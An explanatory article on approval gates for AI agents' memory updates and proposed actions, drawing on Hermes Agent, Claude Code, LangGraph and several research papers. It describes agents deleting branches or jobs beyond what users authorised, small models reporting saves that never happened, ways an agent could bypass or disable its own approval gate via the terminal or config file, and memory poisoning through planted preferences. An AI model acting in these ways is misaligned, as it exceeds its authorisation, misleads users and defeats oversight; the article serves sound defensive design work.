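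### A whole new memory store in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic asks developers to judge the entire memory at once in Claude Managed Agents, its service for building agents on its platform. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a research preview in which Claude reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds conclusions drawn from the sessions. Each run, called a dream, usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. Claude never changes the original store, and the developer can use the new one in later sessions or delete it.

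Reading the whole store reveals problems that reviewers often miss when they check entries one at a time. Two contradictory statements may appear a few lines apart. The developer can also see whether the memory gives a reasonable picture overall or whether, say, most of it concerns a project that ended in the spring.

Seeing what has changed is much harder. Anthropic doesn't describe a list of changes for the developer to approve one by one. A developer could compare the two stores with an ordinary diff, but diffs of reorganised text are hard to read. A sentence that the model moved shows up as a removal in one place and an addition in another, and a merged entry may match neither of the entries it came from. Omissions are the hardest changes to spot, because the new store would still read well if the line about penicillin disappeared.

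Each dream runs in its own session and Anthropic keeps the transcript, so a developer who doubts the result can check what the model read and wrote. But the transcript of a dream that covers a hundred sessions is likely to be far longer than the memory store it produced.

The developer can correct individual memories in the new store before using it. They can also give instructions in advance, for example to concentrate on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. These instructions guide the general approach, and Anthropic warns that asking for a change to a particular sentence usually has no effect.

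The best feature of this design is that a developer can easily undo a decision. If the agent behaves badly with the new memory, the developer can go back to the old store, as long as they kept it, without working out which entry caused the trouble. In Hermes Agent, a user who regrets an approval has to find and repair the entry.

Delay can also cause problems here, because a dream starts from a copy of the memory store while agents may keep writing to the original. If the developer takes two days to review the new store, it will presumably lack whatever the agents saved in the meantime. Hermes Agent refuses an edit if its target has changed, but Anthropic describes no equivalent check for a whole store. Developers can attach both stores to a session, which keeps the recent entries but also brings back the duplicates that the dream removed.

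A dream also doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the result. Anthropic invites developers to inspect the new store, but the sample code in its documentation attaches the store to a session without a review step. The new store holds the proposed changes, and a developer who wants to require approval before the changes are used has to build that step.

The reviewer may also not know enough to check a memory. Developers can inspect a memory store in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for business customers, but the memories may describe someone else. A developer would recognise a garbled entry about Marta but would not know whether she was still working nights.

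### Editing, postponing and rejecting

Marta's entry needed only "in weeks when she works nights" at the end to be true and useful. On Augment Code's review screen, a user can make a correction like this and save it in one step.

The review commands in Hermes Agent can approve or reject an entry but not edit it. Marta could approve the entry and then correct it with `hermes journey edit`, which opens a stored memory in a text editor. Or she could reject it and tell the agent what she meant. On a messaging platform, the new version would also go into the pending store and need her approval. Some people will approve an entry that is almost true and leave it uncorrected because that is easier.

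Users of Hermes Agent can postpone a decision by leaving the proposal alone. It survives a restart, and Nous Research mentions no expiry date. Requests to run dangerous commands lapse after 300 seconds by default, according to Nous Research's *Security*, and the program then refuses the command. The difference makes sense because a command awaiting approval can hold up the current task, which a memory rarely does.

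But a memory proposal can become false while it waits. Marta's restriction ended on Sunday, and the following Wednesday the proposal would still be in her list, unchanged. Expiring proposals after a week would have removed this one, but it might also have removed an entry about her allergy that she hadn't yet approved. Since the pending record includes the time, a program could at least show each proposal's age prominently and suggest that the user check old ones more carefully.

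When Marta rejects a proposal, Hermes Agent drops it. The program checks for exact duplicates only among the entries in memory, so it wouldn't block the same proposal a second time. The default review rereads the whole conversation each time, so the Monday message that led to the first draft may lead to another. In a chat that runs for weeks, Marta might have to reject the same mistake repeatedly, and a single careless approval would add it to memory. A developer who discards the result of a dream has a similar problem, because a second dream over the same sessions may well reach the same conclusions unless the instructions rule them out.

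A list of rejected proposals would help, but a rejection shouldn't block a proposal forever. If Marta moved to permanent night shifts in June, the entry she refused in March might become true. It would be better to store her reason, such as "only that week", with the rejection and give both to the next review. Marta would need a way to see and correct that note, since it would be another stored statement about her.

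### Why the gate has to be code

If the gate were only an instruction to get approval before saving, the model that misread Marta's message would also determine whether her permission was needed, and it could get that wrong for the same reason. It might treat "Nothing before ten this week" as a request to remember the rule, and therefore as her approval.

In Hermes Agent, the model requests a change by calling the memory tool, and the program behind the tool checks the approval setting before writing to the file. If the setting is on, the model can't skip approval by deciding that a change is harmless. A tutorial from Cloudflare, which hosts software, uses the same approach for an agent that adds documents to a knowledge base. Each save pauses until a person approves it, and the person can undo an approved save that turns out to be wrong.

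Code is also more reliable than the model for confirming that a save took place. According to Nous Research, small models, roughly those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, often report saves that never happened. The approval gate can cause a similar misunderstanding. The agent says it will remember something, but the change goes into the pending store and is missing from the next session. Nous Research lists this as something to check when an agent seems forgetful. For edits to ordinary files, it warns that the model may report success after the program has blocked the change, and tells users to rely on the program's report.

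An approval gate in code checks only the writes that pass through it. In an ordinary session, the agent may also have a terminal, where its commands run with the same permissions as Hermes Agent itself. Nous Research acknowledges that its file protections apply to the agent's file tools and that a shell command can bypass them. In principle, then, an agent could add a line to the memory file from the terminal without calling the memory tool. It might also turn the gate off, because the file tools can write to the configuration file that contains `write_approval`, although they can't read it. Nous Research says its file protections reduce accidental damage but won't contain a hostile agent.

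The background review is easier to control. By default it has no terminal and can't write to files directly, so its changes, which are the saves nobody asked for, have to go through the memory and skill tools, where the gate can stop them. To get similar protection in ordinary sessions, a user could run the agent's commands in a container (an isolated environment) without access to the memory folder, and restrict the file tools to a project folder.

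Hermes Agent can use several outside memory services alongside its built-in memory files, each with its own tools for storing information. Nous Research describes `write_approval` for the built-in memory and for skills, so saving information to an outside service may not require the user's approval.

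## When the proposal is to act

A reflection pass that finds a monthly charge in Marta's mail can draft a fact ("Marta pays for a film service") or an action ("cancel it"). Marta may be able to delete a false fact she approved before the agent uses it. But if she approves the wrong action, the agent carries it out on somebody else's system, and editing a memory file won't reverse it.

### From reminders to code

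A reminder is the mildest action a reflection pass can propose. OpenClaw used to infer follow-ups from conversation, so if a user mentioned an interview, the agent might check in afterwards. The feature, which OpenClaw placed between memory and automation, was off by default and had a daily limit. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, the developers removed it in version 2026.8.1, and users who want a reminder now set one up explicitly.

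A message is harder to take back than a memory update, because someone else reads it. A scheduled job can repeat a mistake while nobody is watching. Hermes Agent's background review can suggest a job when it detects that a user keeps asking for the same thing. The program schedules the job only if the user accepts, and it doesn't repeat a suggestion the user has dismissed, though it handles rejected memories less well.

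According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the agent can also create a job in a paused state, with a default note that it awaits the operator's approval. But the agent's scheduling tool includes a command to resume jobs, so the pause protects the user only as long as the agent doesn't resume the job itself. By default, sessions started by the scheduler can't create or change jobs, so one unattended run can't set up others.

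Skills fall between facts and actions, because approving one has no immediate effect but authorises behaviour in every later session that uses it. Hermes Agent can attach skills to a scheduled job and load them at each run. Suppose Marta has a monthly job that uses the expense-claims skill, and she approves the small edit that raises the limit for automatic submission from £200 to £2,000. The job will start submitting larger claims, although its own schedule and instructions have not changed. To judge the edit, she needs to know which jobs use the skill.

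An agent can propose changes to its own program. *Building an Autonomous AI Assistant with Persistent Memory and Self-improving Loops* is a developer's account of spark, an assistant that runs on his home computer and drafts such changes daily. After he approves a plan, spark writes the code in a separate working copy and runs a fixed set of tests. It can't add the code to the live program without approval. Of the eight proposals he lists, he accepted three and rejected three, and two failed during implementation. Tests are needed as well as approval because the code may not work even when the plan is sensible.

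### What an action proposal should contain

To judge a proposed action, the user needs to know exactly what the agent will do, what it will act on and why. They also need to see the evidence and know the expected effect, whether they can undo the action and when their approval expires.

In an invented example, Marta's agent sorts her mail. Early on 10 September, its nightly reflection pass rereads the logs and finds six receipts from a film service, but no notices of anyone signing in since February. It drafts this proposal:

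| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Turn off automatic renewal; keep the account |
| Target | The film account in Marta's name, customer number ending 2086 |
| Reason | The subscription appears to be unused |
| Evidence | Six receipts, March to August, with links to the emails; no sign-in notices since February. The agent can't see what anyone watches on a television |
| Expected effect | Access ends on 20 September; Marta saves £9.99 a month; her other subscriptions stay as they are |
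| Can she undo it? | Until 20 September, by turning renewal back on. After that, she would have to rejoin at £12.99 a month |
| Approval lapses | 19 September at 18:00, or sooner if the price changes or someone signs in |

A shorter proposal, "Cancel the film subscription", could have meant turning off renewal, ending access immediately or deleting the account. Marta could easily reverse only the first. Stopping the agent partway may not help, since Nous Research warns that cancelling a scheduled run doesn't undo what the run has already done.

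The evidence is the weakest part of the case, because the agent infers from the absence of emails that nobody uses the service. A television that signed in two years ago may send no notices, so Marta's mother could be watching a film every Sunday without leaving a trace in the log. If the proposal gave only the reason, Marta would probably agree with it. The note about the television gives her a reason to ask her mother whether she uses the service, which the agent could not have worked out from its records.

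Marta's mother says she has stopped watching, and Marta approves the proposal on Monday 14 September. Before acting, the program should check that the subscription is still active, that the price and renewal date have not changed and that nobody has signed in since the 10th. If a sign-in notice arrived on Sunday night, the program should leave the subscription alone and show Marta the notice. If all the checks pass, it should turn off renewal once, read the account page to confirm the result and save the confirmation with the proposal.

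### When the world changes before the action

Marta gave her approval four days after the evidence behind it was recorded. The situation could have changed in that time, creating the kind of "time of check to time of use" fault that Hermes Agent guards against in memory edits. Such faults can also occur within seconds. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents for this weakness on 66 tasks. They rewrote prompts, monitored for changes and combined the check and the action in one tool. Together, these defences modestly reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' executed runs, from 12% to 8%.

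In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often approvals become outdated in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that distributes jobs among servers. They checked each proposed action against a fixed rule, then checked it again eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, the result changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases. Some actions had become acceptable, but 3.4% to 24.7% of those initially approved were no longer acceptable.

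No people took part, and a simulator step doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of time, so these percentages can't be applied to Marta's four days. But in two of the systems, the verdict had changed in nearly 48% of cases after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. Checking again at the moment of use would have helped there, while approving faster would have helped very little.

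Shraga and colleagues also propose a way to set an expiry time. Their program estimates how long an approval will last as h = m / v, where m is the distance between a measurement and its permitted limit, and v is the measurement's recent change per step. Suppose an action in the sensor network is acceptable while packet loss is at most 10%. If the loss is 4% and has been moving by about one percentage point a step, the approval should last six steps, and the program would not use it after eight. With this rule, the share of approvals that had expired by the time of use fell to between 0% and 1.8%. The rule can still fail if the measurement jumps suddenly, because v reflects only past changes.

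Most personal decisions have no such measurement. Nobody can calculate how quickly Marta's mother might change her mind about films. Dates, such as the renewal on 20 September, are more useful. Timing matters for smaller actions too. By default, Hermes Agent drops a one-off reminder that is more than 120 seconds late, because it may no longer be useful.

The program also has to check the approval itself. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends confirming immediately before the action that the approver still has authority, that nobody has revoked or already used the approval, and that it covers the action and its target. These checks would stop the agent from cancelling twice, but they would not reveal that somebody had signed in on Sunday, so the proposal also has to state the conditions specific to its task.

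*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) combines both kinds of check in a system called EffectMatch, which ties an approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single execution. In the paper's main example, a business approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. If the business then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer applies, even though the proposed action is unchanged.

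EffectMatch also checks what the action did. Updating the invoice might cause the database to create a notification that nobody approved. The program holds the changes in a temporary state, lists them all and compares this list, E, with the approved list, A. It makes the changes permanent only if E = A and it can establish that E is complete. In this case E includes the unapproved notification, so the program reverses both the notification and the invoice update. The agent can't define A from its own request or supply E itself, because it would then be checking its own work.

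If the connection fails after the program sends a payment but before it receives a reply, the program can't determine whether the money went through, and retrying might pay twice. EffectMatch therefore marks the approval as used before it sends anything. Similarly, Hermes Agent labels an interrupted run of a scheduled job "unknown" and doesn't repeat it automatically.

In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected the errors in all 39 combinations of task and fault. Zhang and colleagues chose those faults and controlled the systems. A film company won't hold its database open while Marta's agent inspects the changes. For actions on outside services, the agent's program can usually only check the conditions beforehand and read the account afterwards.

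### Saving and resuming a paused run

An agent that needs approval during a task has to pause without losing its place. LangChain explains how this works in LangGraph, its framework for building agents as a series of steps called nodes.

1. The developer puts a call to `interrupt()` in a node, with the details that the user should see.
2. LangGraph saves the state of the run under a thread ID, preferably in a database, and waits indefinitely.
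3. When the user decides, the application calls LangGraph again with the same thread ID and the decision.
4. LangGraph loads the saved state and restarts the node from the beginning. This time `interrupt()` returns the decision, and the code continues.

If a node emails the film service with a question and then pauses for Marta's approval, it will send the same email again when the run resumes, because the node restarts from the beginning. LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the pause, or to make sure that repeating them changes nothing. It also tells them to check prices, stock and policies again after a long wait. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer adds an expiry time.

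When the approval takes place in another system, such as a company's purchasing software, LangChain recommends treating the resumed run only as a sign that the person has returned, and looking up the decision in that system. If someone has changed the request, it needs a new approval job.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes how a run that pauses for approval can later continue from the same point. In the meantime, the developer can save the run's state in a file or database and shut down the server. Because the developer may also update the agent during a long wait, OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved run and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed beside the new one.

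*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the exact request, much as Hermes Agent saves a pending memory. While the agent waits for approval, it can do other work, which might change the conditions the proposal depends on. If Marta asked it on Friday to move her film account to a cheaper plan, the agent's own change would make the saved proposal out of date.

### How far an approval reaches

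Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples, adapted from the company's incident log, of agents that did more than the user had authorised. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, which can be stored on the user's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

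Another user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to somebody else. In both cases the user had stated a goal, but that didn't mean they had agreed to the target the agent chose.

Anthropic has since built an automatic check that blocks actions like these, but the check can also misjudge consent. It missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions that went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. According to Anthropic, a single earlier approval of something similar doesn't authorise it either.

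Claude Code applies permissions more narrowly than prohibitions, according to Anthropic's current documentation. To clear a block through conversation, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A prohibition such as "don't push" applies to every matching action until the user lifts it. This seems right, because having to answer another question when a permission is read too narrowly is a smaller problem for the user than the work they may lose when it is read too broadly.

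However, Claude Code finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation, so the prohibition can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for anything that must never happen.

These examples come from coding, but the same reasoning applies to Marta. Her approval covers one film account and doesn't extend to her gym membership, even if the agent finds equally good evidence that she has stopped going.

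An agent that rereads its logs can overlook this limit. Marta's approval becomes part of the execution log, and the next reflection pass may draft the memory entry "Marta wants unused subscriptions cancelled." The entry sounds reasonable and is based on a real event, but if she approves it, a later session may treat it as permission to cancel her gym membership. "Marta cancelled her film subscription in September" would be a safer entry. The approval gate should also look for permission in its own approval records, never in memory.

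### Approving a plan, a step or a kind of action

Developers can have the agent ask for approval of a whole plan, of each step, or of a kind of action in advance. The table shows how each might work if Marta wanted help with all her subscriptions.

| Design | What Marta approves | What she can't yet see |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Review my subscriptions and cancel those unused for six months" | Which subscriptions the agent will decide are unused |
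| Step | "Turn off renewal for film account 2086" | What the agent will propose next |
| Standing permission | "Cancel any subscription under £10 that goes unused for six months" | Every future case |

Claude Code's plan mode lets Claude read files and explore a project before it writes a plan, normally without editing the project's code. The user can send the plan back or change it in a text editor. To approve it, they choose between reviewing each edit and letting Claude continue in auto mode, where a second model checks actions for them. The user therefore decides what Claude will do and how closely to supervise it in a single answer. Pressing the keyboard shortcut for changing modes at the approval prompt also approves the plan, so a user could easily approve one by accident.

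Plan approval suits work whose steps depend on each other, because the user can object to the overall approach before the agent starts. But an agent can depart from an approved plan. Spark's developer generates each plan once and doesn't let the model rewrite it, although a line such as "cancel those unused for six months" would still leave the agent to decide which subscriptions to cancel.

With step approval, the user sees the exact target each time but is interrupted much more often. Steps also vary in size. In OpenAI's toolkit, one approval can cover a short series of actions on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and clicking. A user may also approve several harmless-looking steps without noticing their combined effect.

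Standing permission saves the most effort and depends most on its wording. In Claude Code, a user can allow one test command without allowing every command. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad rules that would let Claude run arbitrary code, because those actions would otherwise bypass the second model. OpenAI's "always approve" option applies to a tool for the rest of a run. If the tool cancels orders, a user who chooses this option for one order also approves cancelling any other order in that run.

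OpenClaw offers "standing orders", which give the agent permanent authority over defined areas of work. They are text in a file that the program loads into every session, so they can't enforce their own limits any more than a memory entry can make the agent ask first.

Developers can combine the three designs. In Claude Code, a user can let most actions run in auto mode and add an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for particular commands. Marta could give her agent standing permission to read receipts, approve its plan for reviewing her subscriptions, and require a separate approval for each cancellation. Spark's developer puts purchases and transfers in a class that nobody, including him, can approve. A cancellation wouldn't fall under that ban, even though Marta would have to pay £3 more a month if she changed her mind after the 20th.

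## Which errors review catches and which it misses

Marta could test the film proposal because she knew whom to ask and her agent didn't. Many memory proposals are easier to judge because she can tell from the sentence alone that it is wrong. To judge others, she would have to read the log. Some errors never appear in a proposal, so she couldn't catch them however carefully she read.

### Errors the user can see in the text

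People know things about themselves that their agent's logs don't contain, so they can reject some bad entries after reading one sentence. Marta's agent might draft these four:

| Error | Proposal | What Marta knows |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | "Marta is vegetarian" | She ordered that meal for a colleague |
| Outdated fact | "Marta's manager is Priya" | Priya left in June |
| Passing remark stored as a preference | "Marta doesn't want phone calls" | She had lost her voice that day |
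| Secret | "The door code at her mother's flat is 4471" | The code is right, but she doesn't want it in every prompt |

Marta would probably reject the first two at once. The entry about phone calls is harder to catch, because she did ask people not to ring and the entry is wrong only in what it leaves out. The night-shift entry had the same fault. The door code is accurate, so she only has to decide whether the agent should keep it. A filter may recognise an access token by its length and format, but a four-digit door code looks like any other four-digit number.

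Working assistants make some obvious errors. In *Personal Ops*, Jacob Shore describes a Telegram assistant he built for himself. He sent it a voice note asking it to move whatever he had missed that day to the next day's agenda. It instead created a task called "whatever I missed", because a simple rule had copied the words before "on my agenda". He probably wouldn't have approved that task if the assistant had shown it to him first. The assistant can now ask him to name the task instead of guessing.

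Memory systems also store things that only the assistant said. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave several memory systems simulated conversations with 20 invented users, about 1,500 turns per user, and compared what the systems stored with a list of what they should have stored. They had the assistant mention false details that the user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant recalls the support of the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark.

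Most of the systems ignored only 45% to 57% of these false details. Memobase ignored 81%, but it also missed most of the true facts. Users know who their friends are, so they should be good at catching this kind of error, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. Their eight human annotators checked the quality of the conversations and questions, and no person reviewed what the systems stored.

### Errors that only the log reveals

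Users know less about their agent's tools than about themselves. Duncan Wood (2026), in *AI that breaks, writes down why, and fixes itself by morning*, describes an assistant that manages his calendar, tasks and email and keeps about 20 files of lessons about its work. One lesson is that a task-list service accepts only "ascending" or "descending" as a sort order. Most people couldn't judge that entry without the service's documentation or the error message that prompted the lesson.

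Three more proposals from Marta's agent look reasonable until someone opens the log:

| Error | Proposal | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Two events merged | "The engineer repaired the boiler on 3 March for £140" | A free inspection on 3 March and a £140 repair on 19 March |
| Rule from a single failure | "The council's website rejects PDFs, so send photographs" | One failed upload, during overnight maintenance |
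| Wrong diagnosis | "The surgery booking failed because Marta was logged out; log in again first" | A message that the surgery had no free appointments |

Marta remembers the date, the engineer and the price, which makes the merged entry more convincing. A link to one source could make it even more convincing, since the message of 3 March would confirm that an engineer came, so she needs a source for each detail.

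To judge the rule about PDFs, she needs to know how often uploads have worked as well as when one failed. Provenance usually leads to the evidence for a proposal, but the evidence against it may be in sessions that the reflection pass never opened.

To catch a wrong diagnosis, the reviewer needs the original error message, because the agent's summary already contains the mistake. Later success can also hide the error. If the surgery releases new appointments at eight each morning, an agent that logs in again the next day will get one, and the log will appear to confirm the lesson. Lam and colleagues describe a related case in which an agent learns a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and never looks for the direct way.

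Reading the log doesn't help much if an earlier mistake shaped its contents, as with Marta's dozen late bookings. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Deleting the faulty rule doesn't end it, because the agent can derive the rule again from the unchanged record of its actions.

For their analysis, Wang and colleagues attach to each record a list of the stored lessons in the agent's context at the time. A memory program could show reviewers the same list. Marta would then see that the ten o'clock entry was in the agent's prompt for all twelve bookings, which should make her doubt that the bookings support a stronger entry. The list can't prove that the entry influenced the bookings, as Wang and colleagues point out, but it gives her a reason to go back to what she said on that Monday.

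### What faulty memories do to later work

Three experiments measured how much harm faulty records and lessons do when they stay in memory. None had a person review entries, so they show how much review could help but not how well people review.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved its most similar past tasks and used them as examples. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and then followed one of four rules for adding more. The table gives the success rates.

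| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues call the last rule "human evaluation", but they simulated the human by comparing each result with the known answer. Its results therefore show roughly what a reviewer who made no mistakes could achieve. A real person couldn't match them on the driving task, where success depends on how far the planned path is from the path in the data.

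The driving agent benefited less from a weaker check, in which a language model chose which examples to store. It did better than when it stored everything, but worse than when it stored nothing new. If the people approving updates are no more accurate than that model, an agent could be better off with a fixed memory.

Bad examples do this much damage because the agent imitates its stored examples, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, so the agent copies mistakes as readily as successes. However, the records they studied are complete worked examples, and a short entry about a user's preferences may influence the agent less.

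Wang and colleagues studied lessons, which are closer to what a reflection pass proposes. They ran three models on a household text game, a simulated online shop and a set of simulated science tasks, and let each agent update its memory over ten rounds. On average, agents that kept the records of their past tasks succeeded on 53.5% of new ones, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept only lessons drawn from those records and 49.3% for agents that kept both.

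Wang and colleagues' own design had the best average, 59.9%. It keeps the records, writes guidance for the current task when past results suggest that this will help, and then discards the guidance. When they changed the design to store the guidance for later tasks, success fell in all four combinations of model and task that they tried. The largest fall was from 54.7% to 26.7%, and the smallest was from 96.0% to 92.7%.

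Agents can still benefit from keeping lessons. In all nine combinations of model and task, agents that kept only lessons did better than ReAct, a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks, which fits the gains that Tablan and colleagues reported. Also, nobody had approved these lessons, and Wang and colleagues leave open when checking a lesson would justify keeping it, which we would need to know to judge an approval gate. Discarding guidance after use doesn't put a person in control either, because the agent has already acted on it.

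Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed single errors through 15-turn conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. They put a false statement in the assistant's third reply, then let it enter the assistant's memory, the rest of the conversation, both or neither. The conversation-only case is roughly what happens when a user rejects a false memory entry and nobody corrects the reply.

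When the error was in both places, the assistant's next answer contained it in about 60% of cases. After twelve turns, the figure was 4% for one model and 7% for the other. But the error stayed in memory longer than in the answers, and the models could still repeat it when asked about the subject directly. A user who judged only by the replies would think the error was gone.

Errors that entered through memory generally lasted longer than errors that entered through the conversation, which supports reviewing memory updates before they are saved. Errors left in the conversation can still do harm, though. In a further test, Xiao and colleagues made repairs a few turns after the error. Restoring a clean memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 28%, and doing both removed 98%. Marta should therefore correct a false statement in the chat as well as reject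 the memory entry based on it, especially if her agent rereads the whole conversation at its next review.

These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which the assistant had stored the error, so the results measure how long errors last but not how often the assistant stores them.

### When every rewrite looks reasonable

Xiao and colleagues compared memory kept as a summary, which the model rewrote after every turn, with memory kept as separate entries. The summary gradually lost the error, while the separate entries kept it. This seems to favour rewriting, although a model that drops false statements by accident may also drop true ones.

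Rewriting can also exaggerate an entry. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a user says that they like mildly spicy food. The agent shortens this to "likes spicy food", later changes it to "loves very spicy food", and eventually suggests wings made with one of the hottest chillies. Someone reviewing these changes one at a time would see only a small difference between each version and the one before it. They would need the original remark beside the latest version to see how much the entry had changed.

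Lam and colleagues respond with the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which puts automatic checks between an agent and its memory. SSGM rejects any change the agent proposes that contradicts a set of protected core facts. When the agent reads its memory, SSGM filters entries by source, age and permission. It also keeps a log of raw observations that nobody can alter, and periodically uses it to correct the memory.

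They support these corrections with a short proof. Suppose each rewrite moves the memory away from the truth by at most ε. After T rewrites, the drift could reach T × ε. If the program corrects the memory every N rewrites, the drift can't grow much beyond N × ε. With ε = 0.002, 200 rewrites could produce a drift of 0.4, but correcting the memory every 10 rewrites would limit it to about 0.02.

The proof assumes that each correction brings the memory back close to the truth, which is the hard part. The correcting program has to read "Nothing before ten this week" in the log and notice that the stored entry lacks "this week", which a model has already missed once. Lam and colleagues suggest experiments to test the framework, such as measuring drift over more than 100 turns, but they haven't reported any results.

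The check for contradictions wouldn't have stopped Marta's entry either, unless her core facts included an early appointment she liked to keep. A strict check could also reject true updates, such as a new address that contradicts the old one after someone moves house. Lam and colleagues call this an open problem. A personal agent can solve it simply by showing the user both addresses and asking which is right, since an automatic check is good at finding conflicts and the user usually knows the answer.

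### Entries that someone else planted

Agents read many web pages and documents that their users didn't write. An attacker can put text in one of these so that the agent will store it, which is known as memory poisoning. The stored entry then influences later sessions unrelated to its source.

Memory entries are short, plain statements about what someone likes or does, so a planted entry can look like an ordinary preference. "Marta prefers to book hotels through Northway Travel" (an invented firm) is plausible and contains no command. Hermes Agent's scan for signs of an attack should stop cruder attempts, but this sentence would pass. Marta might also approve it if she booked a hotel last month and can't remember which site she used.

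A reviewer has a much better chance of catching a planted preference if the proposal names its source. If the preference came from a travel site, she has good reason to reject it, since the site is no authority on what she prefers. But an airline's email is the best evidence of when her flight leaves. She has to judge whether the source is reliable for the particular fact, and she can't do that if the program doesn't name it. In Hermes Agent, the pending records for a planted entry and a genuine one could both give the origin only as "background review".

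The record can also omit a claim's original source. Suppose the agent repeats the page's claim in a reply to Marta, and a reflection pass drafts the entry from that conversation. The record may truthfully name the conversation as the source, although the claim began on the web page. The false details in *HaluMem* make this a realistic worry, because the systems often stored what the assistant had said without confirmation from the user. A useful record would make it possible to trace the claim back to the page.

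The argument for showing reviewers where each entry came from is based on how attacks that plant entries work. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lam and colleagues tested whether this information helps people spot a planted entry.

### Facts that never become proposals

If the reflection pass overlooks Marta's penicillin allergy, she has nothing to approve and may assume that the agent knows about it.

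Chen and colleagues measured how many facts memory systems fail to store. The table shows the share of facts each system stored and how it handled changes to those facts during the conversations, such as a new job or an illness.

| System | Facts stored | Changes recorded correctly | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% |
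| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% |

Mem0's share rose from 43% to 65% when Chen and colleagues weighted the facts by importance, so it did better on important facts. But its unweighted share dropped to 3% when they added a large amount of irrelevant conversation. A personal agent's log is probably more like this longer version, since most of what people say to an assistant isn't worth remembering.

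MemOS found the most facts, but it also stored more than half of the false details and produced over four times as many entries as Mem0. A system that misses fewer facts may therefore give its user more to review. MemOS's lead warrants some caution because its developer, MemTensor, employs several of the researchers. GPT-4o did the scoring.

### Correct memories that the agent doesn't use

In his account of his assistant, Wood describes an error that approval of memory changes could not have prevented. The account is one user's report about a system he had been building for three weeks.

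Three of Wood's friends were getting married that year, in different cities. The assistant had learned about one wedding from his calendar, which contained "wedding in cincy, April 18", and about another from his task list, which said "buy tix for Aris's wedding". At some point he corrected the assistant about the two events, and it stored the correction in memory. A few days later, his morning briefing reminded him to buy flights for Aris's wedding in Cincinnati in April, but Aris was getting married in Los Angeles in May.

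The procedure that wrote the reminders read the calendar and the task list but not the memory, where the correction was stored. Even if Wood had reviewed every memory entry by hand and made no mistakes, the assistant would have written the same reminder. Requiring approval for actions might have helped if the assistant had tried to buy the tickets, because a proposal to fly to Cincinnati for Aris's wedding would have given Wood another chance to notice the error.

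Wood changed the procedure so that the assistant first checks each claim in a reminder against memory. In another case, involving a job referral, the assistant corrected one memory but left in place an old reminder to act. Now, when Wood corrects an entry, the assistant searches for every outdated entry on the same subject. In both cases, the assistant fixed only the data until he pressed it to fix the process as well. He doesn't say how often the reminders were wrong before or after the change. He admits that the assistant has to choose to follow many of its rules, so the new check may sometimes fail.

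A correct entry can also make an agent perform worse. Xiong and colleagues found that some stored examples resembled a new task but didn't help with it. They had the program delete examples that had led to poor results over several uses. Even when every added example had passed the comparison with the known answer, these deletions raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. A reviewer checking only for correctness could not have identified those examples beforehand, because their effect became clear only in use.

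Deletion also depends on judging results accurately. When a language model decided which results were poor, deletion lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### Entries that become false after approval

Approval shows only that the user found an entry acceptable on the day they read it. For example, the entry "Marta's manager is Priya" became false when Priya left in June, but the memory file did not change and the user had no new proposal to review. A later reflection pass might detect such a change and draft an update, but most of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested missed more than half of these changes.

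SSGM would handle this by archiving or deleting entries whose freshness value falls below a threshold. An entry's freshness is w = exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, η sets how quickly the value falls and κ sets the shape of the curve.

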